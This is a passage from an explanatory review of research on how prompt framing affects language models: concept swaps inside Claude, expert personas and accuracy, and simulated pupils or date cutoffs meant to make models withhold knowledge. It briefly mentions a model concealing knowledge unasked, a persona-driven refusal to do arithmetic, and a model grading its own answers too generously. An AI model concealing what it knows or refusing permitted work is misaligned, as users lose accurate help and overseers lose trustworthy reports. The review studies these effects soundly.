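Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the residual stream at every token, changing nothing else, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and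 Opus 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers. This suggests that later layers used the new concept to look up a new fact, although the "ant" vector might also have contained some "6" and inserted the answer directly. The same swap, from "France" to "China", changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and failures were most common where the original concept had been faint.

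These interventions left some processing unaffected. After a model had read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token had little effect on MMLU, where the model chooses from a list of answers. On TriviaQA, it reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance to well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. These representations may therefore matter more when a model has to produce an answer than when it has to recognise one.

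In all of these swaps, researchers changed the concept by hand, but one experiment comes closer to showing that a prompt can do the same. To continue a passage with regular line breaks, Claude has to track the length of each line. The lens showed no numbers while it did this, and swapping numbers didn't change where it broke the line. When the prompt asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared at 20 tokens of the prompt and Claude answered 46. Swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65. The wording of the prompt had put the count into a form that the answer depended on. But this prompt asked for the count outright, and an aside such as "keep the line lengths in mind" might not affect the answer to some other question.

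In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the work of Gurnee and colleagues, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the model did moderately worse at arithmetic while holding an unrelated concept in mind. They take this as a sign of limited capacity. The lens finds about 25 active words at a time, but these seem to amount to only about six distinct ideas. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired the research, so they may be inclined to see parallels, but they consider it unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of people.

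Kowalski and colleagues found no such drop in performance when Gemma 3 27B was told to think about an unrelated concept, such as bread, while factoring polynomials. Its accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest, with or without the instruction. The concept stayed detectable at all but perhaps the hardest level, so a model can represent a concept without any measurable effect on its answers. However, an unrelated concept was unlikely to help with algebra, and a relevant one might have affected accuracy.

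The evidence that concepts named in a prompt influence free writing is weaker. Ramnauth and Scassellati report that answers drifted in meaning toward a forbidden concept even when they never named it. For example, a description of a kitchen that avoids the word "knife" might still mention chopping boards. The drift changes the subject matter, but it could come from priming and isn't evidence of better recall.

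A represented concept can also make an answer less accurate. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six models that read both images and text. They introduced a concept through activation steering rather than instructions, by adding a concept vector to each model's activity. They then asked the model what it saw and whether anyone had injected a thought. With a blank image, Gemma-3-27B correctly named the injected concept as a thought, without claiming to see it, in 35% of trials. It named the concept in 3% of trials when the prompt asked for the first word that came to mind. None of the other five models clearly did better than it had with the first-word prompt.

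Putting an unrelated object in the image reduced Gemma's figure from 35% to 3%. In ordinary captioning, where the prompt didn't mention injected thoughts, the injected objects appeared in up to 87% of captions for photographs that didn't contain them. An internal concept can therefore change a factual description, but the model may treat the concept as something in the picture.

Researchers could test whether an instruction can do something similar for stored knowledge by writing two prompts about the tides that both name the Moon, only one of which tells the model to keep the Moon in mind. If the answers to that prompt contained more facts about the Moon, and removing the "Moon" vector removed the extra facts, the instruction would have changed which knowledge the model used. If only the lens readings differed, the instruction would have made the concept easier to detect without changing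 the answer.

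## Does an expert identity make answers more accurate?

People often start a prompt with a line like "You are an expert in physics", hoping to reduce mistakes. Under the conditioning account, this should help only when the model would otherwise have answered as someone less reliable. In experiments, expert prompts have raised accuracy, lowered it, or had no effect. Much of this disagreement arises because the experiments compared the expert prompt with different baselines.

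### What a fair test needs

An expert identity changes several things about a prompt at once. It makes the prompt longer, alters the wording, gives the model a role and names a subject. Several comparisons are needed to separate these effects:

| Compare the expert identity with | A gain would show that |
|---|---|
| No identity | Something about the added text helps |
| Many paraphrases of a neutral identity | The gain is larger than small changes in wording produce |
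| An irrelevant identity, such as a favourite colour | Having just any identity isn't enough |
| An expert in another subject | The match between expert and question matters |

The test also needs enough questions. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, used 27 tasks, and the smallest was a set of 200 logic grid puzzles. Suppose that a model solves 140 of them, so its accuracy $p$ is 0.7. With $n$ questions, the standard error is

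$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} \approx 0.032.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 63.6% to 76.4%. The same model with the same prompt could easily score several points higher or lower on another 200 similar puzzles.

It helps to put the same questions to the model under both prompts and count only the questions where the results differ. If the model is right on $b$ questions only with the expert identity and on $c$ questions only without it, the gain $D$ and its standard error are

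$$D = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

For example, if $b = 14$ and $c = 6$, measured accuracy is 4 percentage points higher with the expert identity, but the interval runs from −0.3 to 8.3 and so includes zero. Pairing roughly halves the uncertainty, since testing the two prompts on separate sets of 200 questions would have given a margin of about 9 points either way. If answers changed at the same rate, distinguishing a true gain of one point from zero would take nearly 4,000 questions.

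These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. The model's answers to the same question can also vary, so a test needs repeated runs. Many researchers avoid this variation by always taking the most probable next token, but a trivial change of wording can still change the answer when two tokens are almost equally probable. This is another reason to include paraphrases.

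Testing many identities can also produce false positives. If 162 identities had no effect, about eight would still differ from the plain prompt by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Anyone who picks the best one should test it again on new questions.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a related test, which used an instruction to reason in four steps instead of an expert identity. Across nine models, the change in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points. The uncertainty interval for every model included zero, so the test didn't establish an improvement, but it didn't show that the prompts were equally good either. Yet scores for one aspect of the written reasoning rose in all nine models. Answers can look more expert without being correct more often, so correctness and style need separate scores.

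### The early disagreement

Salewski and colleagues (2023) reported that models answered questions in a particular field more accurately when given the identity of an expert in that field. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, who reviewed 21 papers on the subject, noted that this study had no control without an identity. Without that control, an expert identity can seem to help only because the other identities lower accuracy. They also found that 15 of the 21 papers had tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which.

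Kong and colleagues (2023) found that role-play prompts improved reasoning. For a task about coin flips, they told the model to play a coin. A coin has no expertise, so if that role helped, it must have been for another reason, perhaps because playing a role led the model to write out more steps.

Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried 162 roles on factual questions and found no reliable benefit. Oh and colleagues add that in this study, automatic methods for choosing the best role often did no better than choosing at random. Knowing that some role will score highest on a given test is little use without a way to predict which one.

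Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that giving a model the identity of someone from certain demographic groups lowered its scores on reasoning tasks. In one case, a model refused to do mathematical calculations on the grounds that it was a physically disabled person. Such a refusal counts as a failure on an accuracy test, but it reflects a stereotype about disabled people rather than a lack of mathematical ability.

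These findings conflict less than they seem to because Salewski's team tested experts matched to the task, Zheng's tested a wide range of roles, and Gupta's tested identities unrelated to the task.

### Thirty versions of a helpful assistant

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, 162 identities covering occupations, nationalities, religions, ideologies and other categories. (Zheng also used 162 identities, but a different set.) For comparison, they used a prompt with no identity, "helpful assistant", and, as an added control, 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant".

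Scores varied more across the 162 identities than across the paraphrases, which stayed close to the score without an identity. The gap was largest for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, where the best identity ("asexual person") scored 38.6 percentage points higher than the worst ("person with fascism ideology"). With 817 questions, chance would separate the best and worst of 162 equally good identities by less than ten points on average, so the identities clearly affected the scores. Averaged over three datasets, GPT-3.5's gap was 20.8 points. GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, at 4.6 points.

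A large gap between identities doesn't mean that experts do well. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked all 193 prompts by their average accuracy across the models on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. The prompt with no identity came first. They then looked at four groups of subjects for which the set contained matching professions:

| Identities | Average rank in their own subjects | Best rank in their own subjects | Rank of no identity in those subjects | Average rank on all of MMLU |
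|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 4 | 1 | 2 | 75 |
| Technology | 22.7 | 5 | 22 | 60.3 |
| Psychologist | 1 | 1 | 3 | 56 |
| Health | 58.6 | 4 | 1 | 90.6 |

The professions did much better in their own subjects than on the whole test, so the subject of the identity affected the models' answers. But the psychologist was the only one that beat the plain prompt without first being picked as the best of several similar identities. The health group contained eleven identities, from surgeons to veterinarians, and even the best of them ranked below the plain prompt. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, which may have been tiny near the top.

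Telling a model that it is a psychologist might make its answers slightly more accurate when the user already knows the question is about psychology. If a company gave its general-purpose chatbot the same identity, the chatbot would probably be somewhat less accurate on everything else.

### Experts, names and favourite colours

A year later, Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 21,575 questions. This time they included irrelevant identities, based on twelve names and six favourite colours, and several kinds of expert. The simplest was an expert in the task's subject, such as biology. A separate model, Gemma-2-27B, tailored the others to each question at three levels of detail. A question about ancient Crete might get an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilization.

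Expert identities either significantly improved accuracy or had no significant effect on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The best results came from Llama 3.1 70B with an expert at the middle level of detail, which significantly improved accuracy on 37% of tasks and never significantly lowered it. With Gemma 2 27B, the most detailed experts lowered accuracy on 22% of tasks, twice as many as they improved.

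Across all models and tasks, the two more detailed kinds of expert improved accuracy significantly, but the broad experts and the simple subject experts did not. Each further level of specialisation added about 0.8 percentage points. Matching the expert's field more closely to the task added only about 0.2 points per level, and in many tasks an expert in an unrelated field did just as well as one in the right field.

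The advantage of the detailed experts is hard to attribute to identity alone. Gemma was given each question before generating the expert's description, so the description also gave the answering model the question's topic. One specialism was "properties of the ceiling function", which hints at the knowledge needed to answer. For the smallest models, with 2 or 3 billion parameters, the hint also came from a much larger model. Giving the topic without an identity ("This question is about the ceiling function") would have separated the two effects.

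Names and colours often affected whether an answer was right, though they were irrelevant to the tasks. For each task, Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared the worst of the irrelevant identities with no identity. The difference was significant for 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the largest drop was almost 30 percentage points.

Part of the 59% rate comes from choosing the worst case. If twelve names had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one name would still look significantly worse about 26% of the time. That is too low to explain the whole rate, and a separate regression also found that names and colours lowered accuracy overall. Larger models weren't significantly more robust to them.

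Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the two largest, which have 70 and 72 billion parameters. The same was true of having a model answer without an identity first and then revise the answer in character. Both methods did more harm than good in the smaller models.

### A loss of factual accuracy?

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) proposed that expert identities help with some kinds of task and hurt others. They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the larger Mixtral, which uses only part of its network for each token. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 12 identities. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician and a humanities scholar, and four were defined by behaviour, such as a critic and a helpful assistant. Each identity had versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens.

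Their headline result comes from MMLU. Accuracy was 71.6% with no added identity, 68.0% with the 5-token version ("You are a mathematician") and 66.3% with the longest. The baseline matches the score of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, so these don't seem to be averages over all six. Full results for five of the models show how much the loss varied:

| Model | No added identity | Average of all 12 identities | Matched identity |
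|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

Adding an identity lowered the score in all five models. Matching the identity to the subject made almost no difference on average, raising the score in two models, lowering it in two and leaving the fifth unchanged. So the harm seems to come from adding any identity, not from expertise.

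Hu and colleagues' "no added identity" condition kept each model's default system prompt, which can itself assign an identity. Qwen's includes the words "You are a helpful assistant." When they removed Llama's default prompt without replacing it, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.0%. Llama's training probably made it depend on a system prompt of the usual form, so part of the loss from any new identity may come from replacing the default prompt.

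#### Problems with the MMLU result

The matched identities weren't always experts. Hu and colleagues had no expert for two of MMLU's four subject domains, the social sciences and a mixed group called "Other", so they used the helpful assistant there instead. In Qwen, scores with the real experts were unchanged, at 68.3% in science and technology and 63.6% in the humanities, so the whole loss came from the two domains that used the helpful assistant. This doesn't fit their summary, in which experts do worse in all four domains. But in the other four models, scores were lower with the real experts, by 0.2 to 19.7 percentage points.

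With the stand-in, Llama scored 68.0% in "Other" but only 21.8% in the social sciences, down from 77.3% by default. A model that had merely lost access to its knowledge should have scored about 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, so something else was probably wrong.

The scoring method may be responsible. For each MMLU question, Hu and colleagues showed the model five worked examples, then took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D was most probable as the next token. If an identity made the model favour one letter, its score would fall even if it knew as much as before, much like the YES bias in Villuri and colleagues' logic test. The model also writes out no reasoning under this method, so an identity can't help by making that reasoning longer or more careful.

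Hu and colleagues found an example in which an expert identity made a written answer worse. They asked Mistral for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without an identity, the model correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one totals less than 3. When told it was a mathematician, it wrongly counted nine outcomes with a total below 3. This is one selected example, but it suggests that a model told to be rigorous may just write a longer wrong answer.

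#### Better answers or better-looking ones?

The experiment also used MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, scored every answer from 1 to 10. With the longest identities, scores rose in five categories: writing, role-play, reasoning (by 0.40), extracting information (0.65) and science and technology (0.60). They fell in coding (by 0.65), humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10).

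Each category had only ten questions, so most of these changes are uncertain. For coding in Qwen, the reported margins were 0.6 points without an identity and 1.0 with one, which together exceed the drop in score. The pattern of five gains and three losses doesn't hold for every model. Matched identities raised Llama's scores in four categories and lowered Mistral's in all eight.

Hu and colleagues suggest that an identity puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which takes capacity away from recalling facts learned in pre-training. The same mode helps with abilities learned in post-training, such as matching a tone or format. As support, they point out that the models trained most heavily to follow system prompts lost the most accuracy on MMLU.

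This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't measure such a mode or a competition for capacity. Hu and colleagues also seem to sort tasks according to their results. They count reasoning without examples among the abilities from pre-training, and explain the lower mathematics score that way. But when scores in the reasoning category went up, they attribute the gain to better structure and formatting. A stronger test would assign each task to a group before anyone saw the scores.

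#### Models trained to reason

The two R1 models in the table learned to reason from text written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Every identity tended to raise their MT-Bench scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever the identity's subject. For example, the Llama version scored 5.35 on reasoning by default, 6.35 with the logical reasoner and 6.24 with the average identity.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra text helped by prompting longer reasoning, and that expertise had little to do with it. They note that reasoning, coding and science made up most of the training text from DeepSeek-R1. A passage of the same length with no identity, such as a description of a garden, would test their explanation directly. On MMLU, where they had no chance to reason, both R1 models did worse with an identity.

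#### Using an identity only when it helps

If expert identities help some answers and harm others, a model could learn when to use them. Hu and colleagues built a system called PRISM to do this. The model writes its own practice questions and answers each one with and without an expert identity. It compares the two answers twice, swapping their order the second time, and keeps the expert-identity answer only if it wins both times. PRISM then trains a small set of extra weights to produce these answers without the identity in the prompt, and a gate switches those weights on or off for each new question.

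On a combined score for open-ended answers, MMLU and refusing harmful requests, PRISM raised Qwen from 71.8 to 73.5, compared with 72.2 for ordinary expert prompts. Qwen's MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%. PRISM avoided the loss of accuracy mainly because its gate used the new weights on only about 6% of MMLU questions.

In an earlier version of the system, Mistral graded its own answers one at a time and preferred the mathematician's answer in 68 of 100 cases. But the outside judge scored the mathematician's answers almost 3 points lower than the default ones. Mistral had apparently given higher grades for length and step-by-step layout, so Hu and colleagues switched to comparing answers side by side.

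### Depth at the cost of clarity

Multiple-choice tests leave out most of what people ask chat models for. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions on medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. They compared four conditions: no role, a generic expert role, a detailed expert role that software picked because its description was most similar to the question, and a detailed expert role that another model, Gemini Flash, picked from a shortlist. The detailed roles came from a set of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which condition they came from.

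| Condition | Accuracy | Expertise depth | Clarity | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| Generic expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Role chosen by similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Role chosen by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The roles made answers deeper but less clear, and hardly changed their accuracy. The average score alone would have hidden this, because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancel out. Answers were also longer with the detailed roles, and judge models tend to give longer answers higher scores. Xiao and colleagues had designed the role prompts to encourage professional terminology, so they had more or less requested some of the gain in depth.

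The effect also depended on the type of question. When the question asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain when climbing stairs, answers written under a role chosen by a model scored slightly higher on average than answers written with no role (4.40 against 4.38). They scored lower when the question asked for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation (4.32 against 4.44).

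All of these scores, including accuracy, are one model's ratings of another model's answers. A model acting as judge can recognise jargon and caution fairly easily, but may miss a mistake that a real cardiologist would notice.

### Training for checkable answers

Post-training can also make a model less sensitive to identities. Oh and colleagues, whose kindergartener comparison came up earlier, measured that sensitivity on 500 competition-style maths problems. They gave 12 models 16 identities, including a maths expert, a carpenter and someone "dumb", and ran each combination five times. Their *stability score* is a model's accuracy under its worst identity divided by its accuracy under its best, so a score of 1 means the identity makes no difference to accuracy.

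The Qwen3 models scored between 0.88 and 0.97. The Llama models' scores rose with size, from 0.50 at 1 billion parameters to 0.93 at 70 billion. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference between the families to Qwen3-32B's reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The smaller Qwen3 models had learned from larger ones.

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the "dumb" identity scored lowest, at 67.5%. The maths expert scored 71.8% and the carpenter 72.6%, a difference well within the variation between runs, so the "dumb" identity's low score doesn't show that expertise helps.

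Oh and colleagues then trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B in different ways on the same easier set of maths problems, which gives better evidence about the cause. These are the results on the harder problems:

| Further training | Worst identity | Best identity | Mean accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 0.619 |
| Imitating written solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | 34.6% | 0.805 |
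| Rewards for correct answers | 34.0% | 49.6% | 46.8% | 0.675 |
| The same rewards, with varied identities | 41.0% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 0.818 |

Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy but made the model only slightly more stable. On easy programming problems, it lowered stability from 0.741 to 0.721. Adding a random identity to each training problem, which Oh and colleagues call PerMix-RLVR, improved the worst case much more. A more stable model isn't necessarily a better one, because imitating written solutions also increased stability, largely by lowering accuracy with the best identities.

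The theory behind the method explains why this kind of training can narrow the gap. Suppose that a model with a certain identity has a probability $\mu$ of solving a problem. If training included that identity and worked perfectly, the probability would become

$$\frac{k\mu}{k\mu + 1 - \mu},$$

where $k$ is greater than 1 and grows as training is allowed to move the model further from its starting point. With $k = 10$, an identity that started at 40% would reach 87%, and one that started at 60% would reach 94%. Both improve, but the worse identity improves more, and stability rises from 0.67 to 0.93. An expert identity then has little left to add.

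### Why the results conflict

Whether an expert identity appears to help or hurt can depend on what it is compared with. In Hu and colleagues' figures for Qwen, the matched identity scored 2.1 percentage points higher than the average identity but 2.7 lower than the default prompt. A difference in baselines may explain why Salewski's team found gains and Zheng's found none. In Luz de Araujo and Roth's rankings, professions also did better in their own subjects than in others but rarely beat the plain prompt.

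What an identity can affect depends on the type of task. On a test scored by the probabilities a model gives to the answer letters, an identity can't lead to better reasoning, but it can still disturb the choice. When a model writes out its work, an identity may help by making it write more, which would explain gains from identities with no relevant expertise. When a judge rates the answer, a more professional style can raise the score even if the facts stay the same. The best evidence of a gain in accuracy is for identities that name the exact topic, which makes them partly a hint.

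Differences between models explain some of the rest. A model that already answers like a careful expert has little to gain from an expert identity, as the conditioning account predicts, and a model trained with a particular system prompt may do worse with a different one. Results from a 7-billion-parameter model are therefore a poor guide to larger models, and those from GPT-3.5 are a poor guide to current models.

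None of these experiments tested expert identities on the leading models of 2026. The small gap between identities in GPT-4 and the high stability scores of the Qwen3 models suggest that the effect on accuracy would be small, but the sensitivity of 70-billion-parameter models to a favourite colour is a reason for doubt. Accuracy could still improve, because even the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested failed to recall many of the facts they had encoded. Asking the models the same questions with a matching expert, an unrelated expert, several paraphrases and the topic alone would show whether an identity helps them recall any of those facts.

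## Can a frame make a model leave out what it knows?

Some frames are meant to make a model use only part of what it knows. A trainee teacher may want to practise on a simulated pupil who can't yet subtract, and an economist may want a forecast that doesn't use any knowledge of the pandemic. This is harder than the conditioning account suggests. On that account, if the frame makes a child the likely speaker, the model should predict what a child would write. In practice, models are much better at sounding like a child than at using only what a child knows.

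A model can leave knowledge out in three ways. As the scholar of 1600, it may simply say less, dropping Newton's name from an explanation that still relies on his physics. It may work out the modern answer and then give a wrong one on purpose. Or it may reason as if the modern theory were unavailable, so that every step uses only what a scholar had at the time. A single answer often fits all of these, but a long series of answers can separate them. A model that really reasoned without a certain fact would fail on the questions that depend on it and still get the others right. (A model may also conceal knowledge when nobody has asked it to, which is a separate problem.)

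### Wrong answers on request

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, told seven models to solve school maths problems as a pupil who is bad at maths. In early trials, describing the pupil in one sentence as above or below average made no difference to the output, so they wrote a long description of the pupil's difficulties, such as counting on fingers and misreading questions. They also told the model to make realistic mistakes and label them. In a further test, the model checked whether its answer suited the pupil and revised it. The table gives average accuracy over three runs of 100 problems.

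| Model | No identity | Weak pupil | Weak pupil, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Senthil Kumar and colleagues write that most models lost less than 5%, but in their results four of the seven lost between 12 and 29 percentage points before any revision. The reasoning model o1 lost nothing, although a judge model rated the contrast in style between its weak and strong pupils at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3. When playing a weak pupil, o1 often made a slip, noticed it and reached the right answer, perhaps because its training had rewarded it for checking its work.

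Even the large drops come from models giving wrong answers on purpose. In the sample prompt, the pupil writes "3 + 4 = 8" and notes that this is a miscalculation. A model can hardly label an error without representing it as one. Claude's 27% therefore shows that it could follow the instruction, but doesn't show that it could reason without arithmetic.

The effect was also fragile. When the description also gave the pupil's racial background, Claude's revised score went from 27% back up to between 88% and 91% for the three groups tested. Adding a worked example with a wrong answer raised Claude's unrevised score from 74% to 93%, though you might expect such an example to lower it.

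### Simulated people who know too much

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) gave GPT models a name such as Ms. Olson and had them fill in that person's answers to general-knowledge questions. With the most advanced model in their main comparison, most of the simulated people gave exactly the right answer to each of ten questions, including the melting point of aluminium (660 °C). The researchers called this problem the *hyper-accuracy distortion*. Earlier GPT models didn't seem to have it, so Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training for truthfulness caused it, though the later models were also larger.

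They also asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old called Alice estimates how long a trip to the Moon would take. Using her fingers and toes, Alice correctly divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour to get 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

Newer models still do this, even when the prompt says outright that the speaker is a child. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compares six models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils, who gave about 72,000 answers to reading comprehension questions. The models got the same texts and questions, and were told to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 who might not always be right. The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. The models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%, with GPT-5.4 at 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash the highest. Random guessing scored 37.8%, but the spread of its scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's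 was.

Balog and Bakken got better results by limiting the information the model could use. In their method, the model reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The software then deletes the text, and the model answers from its list. This cut the gap between the model and the pupils' average from 27.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 28.7 to 12.9 for GPT-5.4. Keeping four facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose, so most of the improvement seems to come from the limit itself.

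The simulated pupils' average score was about right, but their mistakes were largely on different questions from the real pupils'. Question difficulty correlated at 0.90 between two halves of the real pupils. Between Llama with four facts and the real pupils, the correlation was 0.30, lower than the 0.41 for random guessing. Guessing correlates fairly well presumably because some question formats are harder for both guessers and children.

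Deleting the text removes the answer because the answer is in the text. Deletion can't remove knowledge of long division from Alice or knowledge of Newton from the scholar, because that knowledge is in the model's weights.

Models playing someone who knows less than they do slip more often in a conversation than on a test question. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils whose detailed profiles specified what they knew and which misconceptions they should keep. Using transcripts of teachers practising on these pupils, they reran cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much knowledge. In a subtraction lesson, the model showed too much again 62% of the time when it saw only the teacher's last question, and 88% of the time when it also saw the earlier conversation. In a science lesson, the rate rose from 22% to 37%.

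These rates don't show how common such slips are, because the researchers picked cases where this model had already failed. That choice also makes the other models look better by comparison. With that caveat, more capable models generally slipped less often, but raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort made slips slightly more frequent in conversation.

Balog and Bakken found no such benefit from more capable models, and the prompts may explain the difference. Their prompt gave little more than the pupil's age, so the model had to work out what a child would miss, whereas the profiles in the teaching study stated this. A more capable model may be better at following a stated limit but no better at guessing where the limit should be.

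### Characters in a story

A character in chapter three of a novel often can't know what happens in chapter ten. In *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, Wang, You and colleagues (2026) use the term *bounding* for staying within what a character could know at that point in the story. Using 16 novels, they test this by asking the character about something it couldn't know, such as a later plot turn. A judge model gives two scores from 1 to 10, one for avoiding the forbidden answer and one for handling the question well, by expressing doubt, declining or speculating sensibly instead of confidently making something up.

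With an ordinary prompt in English, Qwen3-8B scored 8.85 for avoiding the answer and 6.63 for handling the question. A more structured prompt, which told the model to check the character's limits before replying, raised these to 8.88 and 6.92. The other small models had a similar gap between the two scores, so keeping a secret out of the reply seems easier than replying as someone who doesn't know it.

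A high avoidance score doesn't establish that a model left out something it knew, because a model that doesn't know the answer can't reveal it. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, scored 8.46 and may well not have known the plots. The test needs a check that the model can give the forbidden answer when asked plainly.

The story around a task can also matter more than the persona a model is given. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three text games with the same structure, in which the player investigates a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a stolen diamond. In each game, the player could read documents, talk to people, run tests or move. Three models played 1,890 sessions in total, using ten personas such as "methodical and thorough".

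The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. All three models talked most in the medical game, read most in the computer game and tested most in the detective game. In two of the three models, more talking in the medical game and more testing in the detective game went with less success, so this wasn't good strategy. Personas still had large effects within a single game. The ratio also depends on the choice of stories and personas, and the ten learning styles used as personas may differ less from each other than the stories do.

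The personas whose effects carried over between games named an action in their descriptions. "Prefers learning through conversation" led to more talking in every game, while "high-level thinking" had no consistent effect. Removing the action words from one such persona reduced its consistency across games by 95%.

This experiment measured actions rather than knowledge, but it suggests why "act like a fifth-grader" is a weak frame. A reading test calls for correct answers, and the persona doesn't include any specific mistake the child makes. A model would probably follow a description like "always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger" more reliably. Even then, it would be following a rule about errors, and the prompt writer would have to know the errors in advance.

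### Forgetting everything after a date

A date seems to draw the line without a list of errors. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told models to answer as if their knowledge stopped at a given date, and tested them on three sets of questions:

- Direct questions asked about things that had changed, such as who the US president was, with the cutoff in 2022.
- Word questions asked for definitions of words whose meaning had shifted. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
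- Indirect questions asked about events that a later event had affected. With a cutoff in 2018, the model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know that the pandemic would delay them to 2021.

Averaged over three models and two versions of the prompt, the success rates were about 82.5%, 70% and 19.2%. Two reasoning models did much better on the indirect questions. With one of the prompts, the results were:

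| Model | Direct | Word meanings | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% |

A model can answer a direct question correctly without forgetting anything, just as a historian can name the president in 2022 while knowing who came next. The Olympics question does test whether a model can reason without a fact, because the model has to detect that its answer depends on the pandemic, which the question never mentions.

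The score for word meanings is generous. Let $o$ be a definition written by the model, and let $\text{old}$ and $\text{new}$ be the word's earlier and later meanings, all converted to vectors. The share of the definition's similarity that belongs to the old meaning is

$$r(o) = \frac{\cos(o, \text{old})}{\cos(o, \text{old}) + \cos(o, \text{new})}.$$

The model succeeds if $r$ is even slightly higher with the cutoff prompt than without it. A definition that still mentions the video app could therefore pass if it had moved slightly toward the clock. A random change of wording should pass about half the time, so a 70% success rate is modest.

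Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, looked for better prompts. One has the model restate its cutoff in a sentence before it answers, and another has it first recall relevant facts with their dates. On the indirect questions, where only answers that were correct under the cutoff counted, GPT-4o scored 50.5% with the cutoff alone and 66.4% with both additions. Telling it to think step by step lowered the score to 25.1%.

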